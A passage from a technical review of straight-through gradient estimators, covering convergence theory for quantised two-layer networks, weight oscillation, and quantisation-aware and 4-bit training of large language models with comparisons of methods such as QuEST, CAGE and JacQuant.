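| ReLU: 1 for positive inputs, otherwise 0 | (0.199, −0.199) |
| Identity: 1 everywhere | (0.399, −0.399) |

Both STEs are 45 degrees away from the true gradient. Their second component rotates w towards w*, and their first merely shortens w, which changes no output. More generally, the inner product with the true gradient is

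sin θ · (v · v*)² / (2(2π)^(3/2) ‖w‖)

for the ReLU version and twice that for the identity version. It is never negative in either case, so both pass the test of direction.

The identity version fails because its gradient can stay too large near a local minimum. The population loss can have a bad local minimum where w points directly away from w*. With k = 2 and v* = (1, 0), this minimum is at v = (−1/3, 2/3) and has a loss of 1/6, while the best solution has a loss of 0. The average ReLU gradient for w is zero there, but the average identity gradient has length 0.089. As training approaches this point, the true gradient vanishes but the identity update does not, so the loss starts to rise again.

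Yin and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for the ReLU version or for the clipped ReLU, whose derivative is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. The squared length of the average update is at most a constant times its inner product with the true gradient, so there is no floor. If the learning rate is small enough and w never becomes too short, the loss falls at every step and the weights converge to a saddle point or a minimum, possibly the bad one.

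The negative result applies only to bad minima, where the theorem shows that the identity STE cannot settle. At the best solution, where w = w* and v = v*, the identity STE's gradient formula gives zero, as it does for the other versions.

### Instability on CIFAR-10

Experiments on larger networks gave stronger evidence against the identity STE. Yin and colleagues started from trained full-precision networks, quantised the activations to 2 or 4 bits, and kept the weights in full precision. The table shows validation accuracy.

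| Network | Activations | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2-bit | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2-bit | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2-bit | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The identity STE may have performed poorly just because it never found a good solution. A further experiment tested this by starting from the 4-bit ResNet-20 weights found with the ReLU and clipped ReLU STEs, then continuing training with the identity STE at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Training loss and validation error rose significantly within 20 epochs, and after 200 more epochs at the normal learning rates the network was much worse than at the start.

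Yin and colleagues use their theorem to explain this, arguing that the identity gradient does not vanish at the good minima. The experiment supports that explanation, but the theorem proves it only for the bad minimum of the two-layer network. The ReLU version is safe in two layers, but that guarantee is a poor guide to deeper networks. In the 2-bit ResNet-20, it reached only 48% accuracy and also drifted away from good minima, though more slowly than the identity version.

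### Finite training sets

With finitely many examples, the loss is again piecewise constant, so it has no useful gradient to compare the surrogate with. *Beyond Discreteness* covers this case for a similar network in which the second-layer weights v are known and fixed, and the filter w is binary, with entries ±1/√n. The labels come from a binary filter w*, possibly with added noise. Training uses the ReLU derivative for the activations and passes the gradient unchanged from the binary weights to the latent weights.

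The central result is that with N training examples, the STE gradient is close to

(‖v‖²/5.01) · (w − w*)

for every possible binary w at once. This is the gradient of a simple bowl centred on the correct weights. The error in each entry shrinks in proportion to √(n/N).

A latent weight with the wrong sign therefore gets a strong push back, while one with the right sign moves only because of the error. Let ρ be the largest possible error divided by the strength of the push. If ρ = 0.1, a latent weight that takes the wrong sign regains the right one after one update, then keeps it for at least eight updates. Over a long run, its average binary value is within 0.22/√n of the correct value, so rounding the average gives the correct weight.

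This guarantee for the average needs a number of examples proportional to n². For all the latent weights to have the right sign at the same moment, the proof needs a number proportional to n⁴. In simulations, growth proportional to n² seemed to be enough for both.

If the answers contain noise, the binary weights reach w* repeatedly but can leave it each time. Even at w* the network doesn't fit the noisy answers exactly, so a nonzero gradient pushes the latent weights in a fixed direction until one of them changes sign. The paper regards this as useful because an algorithm that updated the binary weights directly with small steps would never change them.

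The Gaussian assumption mattered. When inputs were 0 or 1 with equal probability, or uniform between 0 and 1, training rarely found a perfect solution, and more data did not help. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation improved the results considerably. Normalisation also helped a small binary convolutional network on MNIST, raising its training accuracy from about 30% to 96%.

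Unlike this model, real networks also have many layers of steps, no known output layer, and no binary network that generated the data. The required sample size also depends on v, and it grows with k² as well as n² if all k patches have equal weight.

### Many inputs and a floor

Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, simplify the network further, to linear regression, which lets them describe the whole course of training. The model rounds its weights and its Gaussian inputs to a few levels, and training uses each example once. As the input dimension grows, randomness averages out, and the error over time can be described by two differential equations, one for the length of the latent weight vector and one for its overlap with the true weights. To derive these equations, Ichikawa and colleagues assume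 that the rest of the latent weight vector looks like Gaussian noise.

Simulations with 500 to 900 inputs matched the equations closely. The error typically stayed on a plateau, fell sharply, and then levelled off. The quantiser's range affected both the timing and the final error. With 3-bit weights, a range of ±0.25 gave slow training and a high final error, while moderate to large ranges did better.

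For very small learning rates, they calculate the final error exactly. If the inputs are not rounded and all true weights are equal, as in their simulations, rounding the weights adds

Δ²p(1 − p)

to the error, where Δ is the gap between neighbouring levels and p is the position of the ideal weight between them, from 0 at the lower level to 1 at the upper one. This is the average squared error of a weight that spends a share p of its time at the upper level and the rest at the lower level.

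The latent weight in the earlier 2-bit example did this, with one update at 0.25 for every four at 0.75. Its ideal value was 0.65, so p = 0.8 and the formula gives 0.04, which matches the cycle's average squared error of (0.16 + 4 × 0.01)/5. A weight that stayed at 0.75 would have a squared error of 0.01, so the cycling makes the error four times as large. Lowering the learning rate does not reduce it.

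### Latent weights that oscillate

Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) study this cycling in practice in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*. They show that the fraction of time a single weight spends at the further level equals the distance from its ideal value to the nearest level, divided by Δ. In the example, this is 0.1/0.5, or one update in five. The learning rate changes how far the latent weight swings around the rounding boundary, but not how often it crosses.

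In MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, many 3-bit weights were still jumping between levels at the end of training on ImageNet. The jumps corrupted the running averages that batch normalisation collects during training and uses afterwards. Recomputing these averages raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5%. In ResNet-18, recomputing them gained less than 0.1 points, because each output sums many weights whose jumps largely cancel.

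The jumps also left the weights at a poor combination of levels. When Nagel and colleagues searched for the best level for each oscillating weight after training, the training loss fell from 1.357 to 1.307 and accuracy rose to 70.1%. Freezing weights during training once they began to oscillate gave 70.3% accuracy.

The weight in the 2-bit example oscillates even though the derivative with respect to its rounded value is exact, which counts against the common explanation that the STE's bias causes oscillation. Nagel and colleagues also question whether "bias" means anything for deterministic quantised weights, since the latent weights never affect the output directly.

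Changing the surrogate derivative can't stop the cycle either. A positive surrogate only rescales a weight's updates, so those on the two sides of the boundary still point towards each other. Nagel and colleagues instead add a term that pulls the latent weight towards its current level:

w ← w − ε(q(w) − w* + 2λ(w − q(w)))

where q(w) is the rounded weight, w* the ideal value, ε the learning rate and λ the strength of the pull. In the example, with inputs of unit variance, λ = 0.5 lets the latent weight rest at 0.65, where the two forces cancel and it rounds to 0.75. Below λ = 0.2 the resting point lies across the boundary, so the cycle continues. Above λ = 0.8 a weight that starts at 0.25 can get stuck there, at the wrong level.

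*Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (Yang and Aamodt, 2026) reports the same sensitivity in a larger regression problem. The plain STE had an error of 0.081. The added pull reduced it to 0.030 with a good setting and raised it to 0.375 with a bad one. Replacing rounding with random noise during training nearly eliminated oscillation, but the error was 0.087 because training then minimised the loss of the noisy weights instead of the rounded ones.

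Their own method has no settings to tune. After each update, it sorts a layer's weights and replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution, keeping their order. This limits how many weights can gather at a boundary, and it reduced the error to 0.045. In language models with 1-bit or 2-bit weights and activations, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in all but one tested configuration. In the largest model, with 610 million parameters, perplexity at 1 bit fell from 25.9 to 24.5. The benefit was small and inconsistent when training was short.

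Oscillation may also be useful. In *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025) added a penalty to cause it. On ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, the weights matched the accuracy of quantisation-aware training at 3 bits or more, and stayed close to full-precision accuracy when quantised with more bits than the target. A weight that has to work at two neighbouring levels during training is plausibly less sensitive to the choice of level.

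### A case with an exact loss

*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* analyses a different two-layer network, in which the identity STE does well. The network has binary hidden units, output weights with fixed signs, and hidden weights that all start at zero. Training uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a given margin.

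Under these conditions, the weights of every hidden unit remain multiples of a single vector u. If the network is wide enough for each correct answer to clear the margin, the update for an example x with label y = ±1 is

u ← u + εyx if y(u · x) ≤ 0, otherwise no change

This is the perceptron rule, whose loss is max(0, −y(u · x)) for labels of ±1. The loss is convex, and the update follows its exact subgradient (a gradient extended to functions with corners), so standard theory applies without assuming Gaussian inputs.

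The paper bounds how much the trained weights change, on average, when one of n training examples is replaced. It uses this to bound the convex loss on new data. With n² updates, the excess over the loss of any fixed weights u shrinks as 1/√n. This bound implies little about accuracy, because u = 0 makes the loss zero without classifying anything.

A separate bound covers classification errors. Suppose some unit vector separates the two classes by a margin γ, and no input is longer than R. After one pass through n examples, a classifier picked at random from those produced during the pass has an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n). For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1%. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

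Because the weights start at zero, the hidden units are copies of one another up to sign and scale, so the network is only a linear classifier and extra width adds no expressive power. The argument would not hold with random starting weights, a trainable output layer or a second hidden layer.

### What could carry over to spiking networks

The perceptron result carries over most easily to a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron without a reset. Its membrane potential at a given time is a weighted sum of filtered input spikes, and a constant extra input can represent the threshold. If the task is to fire or stay silent at one fixed time, the identity surrogate with a suitable loss gives the perceptron rule, and the error bound applies to the filtered inputs.

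A reset breaks this, because it makes the potential depend on the neuron's own earlier spikes. A trainable hidden layer also breaks it, because the inputs then change during training. The networks that Zenke and Vogels trained with a constant surrogate did about as well as networks without a hidden layer, which is consistent with their acting as linear classifiers. But these networks did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem can't explain the result.

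There are more obstacles to applying the two-layer theorem of Yin and colleagues to spiking networks. Its proof requires an input distribution that is the same in every direction, which spike trains of zeros and ones don't have. Many independent input spikes can make the potential roughly Gaussian, but the theorem also requires independent patches, and the potentials at neighbouring time steps share input spikes. The firing threshold is also positive instead of zero, so the length of w affects the output. Finally, the theorem covers surrogates that are zero below the threshold, whereas spiking surrogates usually peak at the threshold and give silent neurons a gradient too.

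The failure that *Beyond Discreteness* reports on inputs of 0 and 1 could also occur in spiking networks, because spikes take those values. Normalisation fixed the failure there, and the spiking networks that Walker and colleagues trained with surrogate gradients were also more accurate with batch normalisation. Normalisation has other benefits, though, so this result only suggests that it fixed the same problem.

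The general theory of biased SGD has the weakest requirements. A spiking network with smooth escape noise, simulated for a fixed number of steps, has a differentiable expected loss. The theory also requires constants b and c that hold throughout training, but it doesn't require Gaussian inputs or a particular architecture. In a feedforward network with the reset path cut, these constants might not depend on the length of the simulation. With recurrent connections, surrogate errors can multiply over time, and any bound built from the individual errors would quickly become useless.

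## Quantised training of large language models

The convergence theorems for STEs cover only networks with one or two layers, so evidence about gradient bias in large language models has to come from training runs. Researchers seldom measure the bias itself in these runs, and usually compare the final loss of a quantised model with that of a full-precision one, or the plain STE with a proposed replacement.

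### Where language models use the estimator

Before releasing a language model, some developers use quantisation-aware training (QAT), in which they continue training the finished model with rounded weights. They then publish the rounded version, which needs less memory. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the straight-through estimator, in its clipped identity form, as the most widely used backward rule for QAT. *Attn-QAT* (2026) extends QAT to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to others, and tests it on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1-70B. Google publishes 4-bit QAT checkpoints, but *QUASAR* (2026) notes that the recipe is unpublished, so outsiders can't check which estimator Google used.

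Low-bit pretraining rounds the weights, and sometimes the activations, from the first training step, while the backward pass stays in higher precision. The BitNet models are well-known examples. In some of them, each weight has three possible values and so carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

4-bit training also rounds the gradients. A linear layer needs three matrix multiplications per training step: one for its output, one to pass the gradient back to its input, and one for the gradient of its weights. 4-bit training rounds the inputs to all three, and recent NVIDIA chips can multiply the rounded values much faster. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters trained this way on 10 trillion tokens. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a smaller model that was trained in 4-bit on about 4.5 trillion tokens before switching to BF16, a standard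 16-bit format. The 4-bit stage ran about 20% faster than BF16 training.

Both models use NVFP4, a format with the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale that maps the largest of them to 6, so almost no values need clipping. Training uses the identity STE, which passes gradients through the rounding unchanged to latent weights in 32-bit precision.

The identity has a better justification for rounding than for a single threshold. Yang and Aamodt show in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) that adding uniform noise one bin wide before rounding makes the average output equal to the input, which has slope 1. The constant 1 therefore matches a noise distribution if the levels are evenly spaced and nothing is clipped. The remaining bias is the one calculated earlier for a single random unit. For a value that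 lies a fraction p of the way between two levels Δ apart, and a loss with curvature c, it is

cΔ(p − ½)

Each extra bit roughly halves Δ over a fixed range, and so roughly halves this bias. Deterministic rounding in the forward pass adds the selection bias described earlier.

### Errors from rounding the gradients

Rounding the gradients creates a bias separate from that of the substitute derivative. If a scaled gradient is 0.2 at each of 1,000 steps, rounding to nearest turns it into 0 every time, because 0 is the nearest NVFP4 level.

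Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring levels at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. It rounds 0.2 up to 0.5 with probability 0.4 and down to 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 steps the total averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 8.

The drawback of stochastic rounding is added variance. For values spread evenly between two levels Δ apart, its mean squared error is Δ²/6, compared with Δ²/12 for rounding to nearest. Gradients can tolerate this because the optimiser averages them over many steps, while extra error in the forward pass disturbs every output. NVIDIA therefore recommends stochastic rounding for gradients and rounding to nearest for weights and activations. When its researchers continued the 12-billion-parameter run from 3.43 trillion tokens without stochastic rounding, the loss got worse. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models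 with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, also attributes poorer convergence to the bias of deterministic gradient rounding.

Stochastic rounding does not reduce the STE's own bias, because on average it gives the same gradient as exact arithmetic, and that gradient still treats the forward rounding as the identity function.

Another error arises if the forward and backward passes use different rounded copies of the same weight. NVFP4 forms its blocks along rows in the forward pass and along columns in the backward pass, so the same weight can round to two different values. Backpropagation then differentiates a slightly different function from the one the network computed. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale.

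Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared ways of rounding in the backward pass on a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Their best recipe replaces stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which combines random rotations with a corrective rescaling to give unbiased gradients with less error. This change, together with a better choice of scales for the other backward inputs, gave the largest single improvement in the recipe. But when they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16, they could not distinguish the results of four backward schemes, including one that reduces rounding error without correcting bias, so gradient-rounding bias apparently did little harm in that setting.

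### QuEST's trust mask

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes both passes of low-bit pretraining. In the forward pass, it applies a Hadamard transform before rounding. This multiplies a list of values by a scaled matrix of 1s and −1s, which spreads outliers across the list and can, for example, turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). QuEST then places the rounding levels to minimise the squared error for a normal distribution. In the backward pass, it blocks the gradient wherever the rounding error exceeds half a bin, on the reasoning that large errors make the gradient unreliable.

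With evenly spaced levels, only values beyond the outermost level can have errors larger than half a bin. The "trust mask" is therefore a clipped identity whose cut-off lies half a bin outside that level. For normally distributed values, it blocks the gradients of about 5% at 2 bits and 0.7% at 4 bits. Because the mask acts on the transformed values, reversing the transform gives every original weight some gradient.

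Panferov and colleagues also checked gradient quality in an 8-bit model with 30 million parameters. They compared the gradients at each block's output with those obtained without rounding activations. With QuEST, the cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 or above even in deep blocks, while the plain STE gave low and erratic values. They caution that a low value need not mean a poor estimate, because rounding also changes the forward pass.

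Yang and Aamodt compared QuEST with LSQ, an STE method that learns the spacing between levels. With 2-bit weights and activations and 50 million non-embedding parameters, the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 33.28 for LSQ and 32.28 for QuEST. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the backward rule, because QuEST also changes the levels and adds the transform.

### CAGE and the pull towards the grid

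Tabesh, Safaryan and colleagues (2025), in *CAGE*, follow each ordinary optimiser step with the kind of pull that Nagel and colleagues used against oscillation:

w ← w − ελ(w − q(w))

As before, q(w) is the rounded value of the latent weight w, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Early in training, the weights change levels so often that the corrections mostly cancel out, so CAGE leaves the pull off for the first 80% to 95% of training and then increases it gradually.

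The CAGE experiments used Llama-style models with 30 million to 800 million parameters, with QuEST as the baseline. At 800 million parameters and 4-bit weights and activations, CAGE lowered perplexity from 12.48 to 12.18, compared with 11.70 in BF16. In the smaller models, CAGE at 3 bits had a lower loss than QuEST at 4 bits. When Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned with 4-bit weights and activations, CAGE roughly halved the accuracy lost to quantisation.

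CAGE stands for "curvature-aware gradient estimation". One version scales the correction by Adam's running statistics, a rough measure of curvature, but the version used in most of the experiments does not. Both reached nearly the same perplexity, so curvature does not explain the gain, which Tabesh and colleagues attribute mainly to the direction of the correction.

CAGE is better understood as a regulariser than as a correction for STE bias. It keeps latent weights close to their rounded values, so that rounding changes the model less. Its convergence theorem doesn't show that it removes the bias, because the theorem assumes an unbiased gradient at the latent weights and a smooth quantiser, whereas the algorithm takes its gradient at the rounded weights and uses a discontinuous quantiser.

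Tabesh and colleagues also compared CAGE with LOTION, a method that approximates the loss under random rounding and so has a better-defined objective than the STE. In a 100-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights, LOTION's loss stopped improving while CAGE's continued to fall. They had to write their own version of LOTION, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

### Zeroth-order correction

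A zeroth-order method estimates a gradient from loss values alone, as evolution strategies do. Yang and Aamodt tested such a method on MNIST, using a network with two trainable layers and 2-bit weights, and found that it could beat the identity STE, but only with orders of magnitude more computation.

Their own method, FOGZO, uses the STE gradient to choose where to measure. With ĝ as the STE gradient scaled to length 1, s as a random sign and u as random noise, it forms a direction and measures the loss on both sides:

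v = √β · sĝ + √(1 − β) · u

G = [L(θ + δv) − L(θ − δv)]/(2δ) · v

Here θ is the list of weights and δ is the size of the perturbation. The setting β determines how far FOGZO relies on the STE. If ∇ is the gradient of the loss after smoothing by the noise, the average of G is approximately

βĝ(ĝ · ∇) + (1 − β)∇

The first term rescales the STE gradient by the slope measured along it. If a step using the STE gradient would increase the loss, ĝ · ∇ is negative and the step reverses. The second term is the unbiased part.

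FOGZO needs two extra forward passes per step. With 2-bit weights and activations, it lowered QuEST's perplexity from 37.75 to 37.37 at 30 million non-embedding parameters, and from 22.90 to 22.72 at 200 million. It lowered LSQ's perplexity from 39.06 to 37.38 at 30 million. Yang and Aamodt also compared FOGZO with the STE at equal training time, using a weight-quantised model with 30 million non-embedding parameters and giving the STE extra data. After 3.7 hours, FOGZO reached a perplexity of 37.93 and the STE reached 38.25.

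In the runs with quantised activations, however, 1 − β was never more than 10⁻¹⁰. The average update therefore contained at most a ten-billionth of the smoothed gradient outside the STE's direction, so the gains can't come from correcting that direction in general. They may come from the measured step length, occasional reversals or the noise.

### JacQuant's learned slopes

Yi, Vivekraja and colleagues (2026), in *JacQuant*, replace the constant 1 with a learned slope b for each group of weights, for example 128 at a time. Every 50 to 200 steps, they perturb the latent weights by a random vector d and record the change r in the rounded weights. The new estimate of the slope is

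b = (r · d)/(d · d)

limited to between 0 and 1 and averaged with earlier estimates. A group with many weights beyond the outermost level responds little, so its slope falls. In a 2-bit quantiser whose top level is 0.75, for instance, a weight at 1.1 rounds to 0.75 whether a perturbation adds or subtracts 0.1.

Yi and colleagues left the forward quantiser unchanged, so their comparison is cleaner than QuEST's. The baseline in this table is ParetoQ, an STE method for very low bit widths, and the perplexities are measured on WikiText-2.

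| Model | Weight bits | Activation bits | ParetoQ | With JacQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 1 | 16 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 1.58 | 16 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 2 | 16 | 13.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 1.58 | 8 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2 | 16 | 9.79 | 9.71 |

JacQuant added 1.2 points to ParetoQ for the 2-bit 1B model, but only 0.1 to WinQ, a stronger baseline. Most of the gain with ParetoQ was therefore available from a different training method that still used the STE.

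JacQuant's theory bounds the bias relative to a smoothed quantiser, but both methods use the same gradient of the loss at the current rounded weights. The bound therefore covers errors in the quantiser's slope but not the error caused by the loss's curvature. A positive factor shared by a group of weights also can't change the relative sizes of their updates, so it can't adjust the clipped weights separately from the rest of the group. Like the weight surrogates discussed earlier, it acts as a learning rate, which Adam largely cancels.

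### Moving the rounded weights directly

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, analyse quantisation-aware training (QAT) as descent on the rounded weights alone. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B with "2-bit" weights, which take three values in their quantiser. The loss at the latent weights rose substantially during training, while the loss at the rounded weights stayed much lower. Explanations of QAT that require the latent model to improve can't account for this result.

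When a rounded weight jumps by Δ, the loss changes by the gradient times Δ plus half the curvature times Δ². In the earlier example of one latent weight, the curvature is 4, the jump is 0.5 and the gradient at 0.25 is −1.6. Moving up to 0.75 therefore changes the loss by −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. At 0.75 the gradient is 0.4, so moving back down changes the loss by −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, even though the move follows the negative gradient. A smaller learning rate makes jumps rarer but no smaller, so it does not guarantee a lower loss.

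QAR drops the latent weights and stores only the level of each weight. It moves a weight one level against its gradient g with probability ε|g|/Δ, where ε is the learning rate and Δ is the spacing between levels, so the average movement equals an ordinary gradient step. At low bit widths, QAR raises this probability for weights with large gradients and lowers it for the rest.

For Llama-3.2-3B after 10,000 steps, perplexity on web text at 8 bits was 11.09 with QAT and 11.06 with QAR. At 4 bits, it was 14.15 with QAT and 14.41 with QAR. With three levels, it was 359 with QAT and 202 with QAR, but both models were useless in practice and gave almost no correct answers on a word-prediction test. QAR also cut peak memory by up to 26.3%. It takes its gradient at the rounded weights, as the STE does, so its gains are not evidence about the substitute derivative.

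The poor three-level result must have come mainly from other parts of the training recipe, not from a limit of the STE. With three-level weights, a Llama 3 model of the same size trained with ParetoQ had a perplexity of 13.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 780 for the QAT baseline of Xu and colleagues. The evaluations differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

### What the bias could cost

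The table gives each method's result at the largest size for which a direct comparison of perplexity is available.

| Method | Parameters | Weight and activation bits | Baseline | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEST | 50 million | 2 and 2 | LSQ | −3.0% |
| CAGE | 800 million | 4 and 4 | QuEST | −2.4% |
| FOGZO | 200 million | 2 and 2 | QuEST | −0.8% |
| JacQuant | 8 billion | 2 and 16 | ParetoQ | −0.8% |
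| QAR | 3 billion | 4, activations not quantised | QAT | +1.8% |

Each of these percentages has a plausible explanation other than the STE's bias. QuEST changes the forward pass. In Tabesh and colleagues' experiments, removing the Hadamard transform raised QuEST's perplexity at 800 million parameters from 12.48 to 12.80, a larger effect than CAGE's. CAGE regularises the weights. JacQuant rescales updates and can include a variance-reduction step. FOGZO and QAR each have an extra setting that their developers tuned.

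The gains from QuEST and FOGZO also overlap. At 30 million parameters, LSQ started 1.3 points behind QuEST, but with FOGZO the two finished at 37.38 and 37.37. If QuEST and FOGZO removed different parts of the bias, their gains should add up.

Small gains don't prove that the bias is small either, because none of these methods follows an unbiased gradient of the quantised model's expected loss, and all of them could leave most of the bias in place. The MNIST experiment did use an accurate zeroth-order gradient, but on a network with about 8,000 weights.

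Comparison with the full-precision model puts a firmer limit on the harm done by gradient bias. Removing the bias should not make a quantised model better than an unquantised one trained on the same data, so the bias can account for at most the gap in loss between them. For QuEST at 4 bits and 800 million parameters, this gap is 0.065 nats per token, or 6.7% in perplexity. CAGE closes more than a third of it. Some of the rest must come from the limited precision of the weights and activations, which no gradient estimator can restore. At 1 or 2 bits the gap is much wider, so the limit is too loose to be of much use.

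### Gradients that lead back to a low-loss basin

Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, argue that taking gradients at the rounded weights is useful in itself. They picture the loss as a valley with a nearly flat floor and steep walls. Full-precision training reaches the floor, but rounding can push the weights up a wall.

Suppose the loss is zero for a weight w between −0.35 and 0.35 and 50(|w| − 0.35)² outside that range, and the quantisation levels are multiples of 0.5. Full-precision training has left the weight at 0.3, where the gradient is zero, so further full-precision training would not change it. But 0.3 rounds to 0.5, where the loss is 1.125 and the gradient is 15. With a learning rate of 0.001, four STE updates lower the latent weight to 0.24, which rounds to 0, where the loss is zero.

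In this example, the STE gradient is the exact derivative at the rounded weight, but it is entirely bias when compared with the gradient at the latent weight, and training succeeds because of it. The example is therefore better evidence that the latent model is the wrong reference than that bias is beneficial. QuEST is based on the opposite view, since Panferov and colleagues aim to minimise the difference between the gradients at the latent and rounded weights. If that difference were zero, QAT would follow the same path as full-precision training.

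Li and colleagues used image classifiers to test whether the advantage of quantisation-aware training (QAT) comes only from extra training. They trained one copy of a ResNet with QAT for its last 20 epochs, and another in full precision for the same 20 epochs before rounding it. The QAT copy did better, most clearly at low bit widths, so extra training alone doesn't explain the advantage.

Under their theorem, the rounded weights return to the basin in a finite number of steps if strict conditions hold. Even in the simplest case, the rounding error of the whole weight vector must be less than half the basin's radius. The one-weight example violates this condition and still recovers, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem predicts slower recovery with fewer bits, and faster recovery in larger models if their basins are wider.

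There is less evidence for language models. In an experiment with one random seed, Li and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 213 million parameters and rounded its weights to 4 bits. GPTQ, a standard method for rounding a finished model, moved the weights into a region of high loss, while QAT moved them a shorter distance in a nearly perpendicular direction. Along the straight line from the full-precision weights to the QAT weights, the loss fell at first. This suggests that the original model could still improve, so extra training may account for part of QAT's advantage here.

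### Does the gap shrink with scale?

Panferov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss in which quantisation multiplies a model's effective number of parameters by a constant that depends on the bit width: 0.02 at 1 bit, 0.16 at 2 bits, 0.43 at 3 bits, 0.70 at 4 bits and 1.02 at 8 bits. A 4-bit model with 100 million parameters therefore performs like a full-precision model with 70 million, and 8-bit quantisation does not measurably reduce performance.

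This formula can't show whether the loss gap shrinks as models grow, because it assumes this by using the same constant at every size. The perplexities that Tabesh and colleagues report for 4-bit weights and activations are more informative. All these models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | BF16 perplexity | QuEST, excess over BF16 | CAGE, excess over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
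| 30 million | 24.72 | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| 50 million | 21.49 | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| 100 million | 17.92 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 200 million | 15.42 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| 430 million | 13.18 | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 800 million | 11.70 | 6.7% | 4.1% |

With CAGE the gap shrinks steadily, but with QuEST alone it shows no clear trend. Whether the gap shrinks thus depends on the training method, even within one series of models.

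At lower bit widths, the increase in perplexity shows no sign of shrinking as models grow. In Yi and colleagues' results, ParetoQ with 1.58-bit weights raises perplexity by 54% for the 1B model and by 70% for the 3B model. The 3B model also had 8-bit instead of 16-bit activations, which may explain part of the difference.

Only isolated results exist for larger models. NVIDIA's 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters had a loss less than 1% above that of an 8-bit version for most of training, and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version, but it was about 3 points behind on coding tests. With the recipe of Agrusa and colleagues, the final loss was within 1.2% of BF16 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for the 30-billion-parameter model. These two models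 differ in design and data as well as size.

*Attn-QAT* reports that Qwen3-14B fine-tuned with 4-bit attention matched the BF16 version's benchmark results almost exactly. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was instead given continued pretraining, a gap with BF16 remained, which *Attn-QAT* attributes mainly to a short training run and a lack of tuning.

Longer training can widen the gap. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer quantised diverged after 300 billion. The largest QuEST and CAGE models were trained on only 80 billion. Full quantisation is not always unstable, however. *Dory1.0-4B* completed its 4-bit stage even though its first and last decoder layers were quantised too, and its design, which normalises the network's internal signals, may have helped.

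NVIDIA's gap widened when the learning rate fell, and switching to BF16 for this final phase reduced it. The constant bias described earlier would produce this pattern, but the improvement can't be attributed specifically to a less biased gradient because BF16 removes almost all the rounding error from both the forward and backward passes.

None of these studies trains a series of models above 800 million parameters with the same recipe, bit width and number of tokens per parameter, and none compares the STE with an accurate unbiased estimator in a language model of any size. The gap in loss is therefore fairly well known at a few model sizes, but we don't know how much of it is due to gradient bias at any of them.

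## Routers, codebooks and sparse autoencoders

Large models contain other discrete steps besides rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the model's subnetworks, and many image generators represent a picture as a list of entries from a fixed codebook. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models, switch features on and off at a threshold. Routers and codebooks choose among many options, so they need estimators that handle more than a single binary unit.

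### Estimators for a choice among several options

Suppose a model picks one of n options at random. Each option i has a score θᵢ, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities πᵢ = exp(θᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(θⱼ). The vector D has a 1 at the chosen option and 0 elsewhere. If fₖ is the loss when the model picks option k, the exact gradient of the expected loss is

∂E[f]/∂θₖ = πₖ(fₖ − E[f])

Computing it takes n evaluations of the loss. The categorical STE needs only one. It takes the slope of the loss at the sampled choice, ∇f(D), and multiplies it by the derivative of softmax:

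ĝ = (diag(π) − ππᵀ) ∇f(D)

where diag(π) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, prove that the average of this estimate replaces every loss difference fᵢ − fⱼ with a straight line that has the slope at option j. This is the same approximation that the STE makes for a binary unit.

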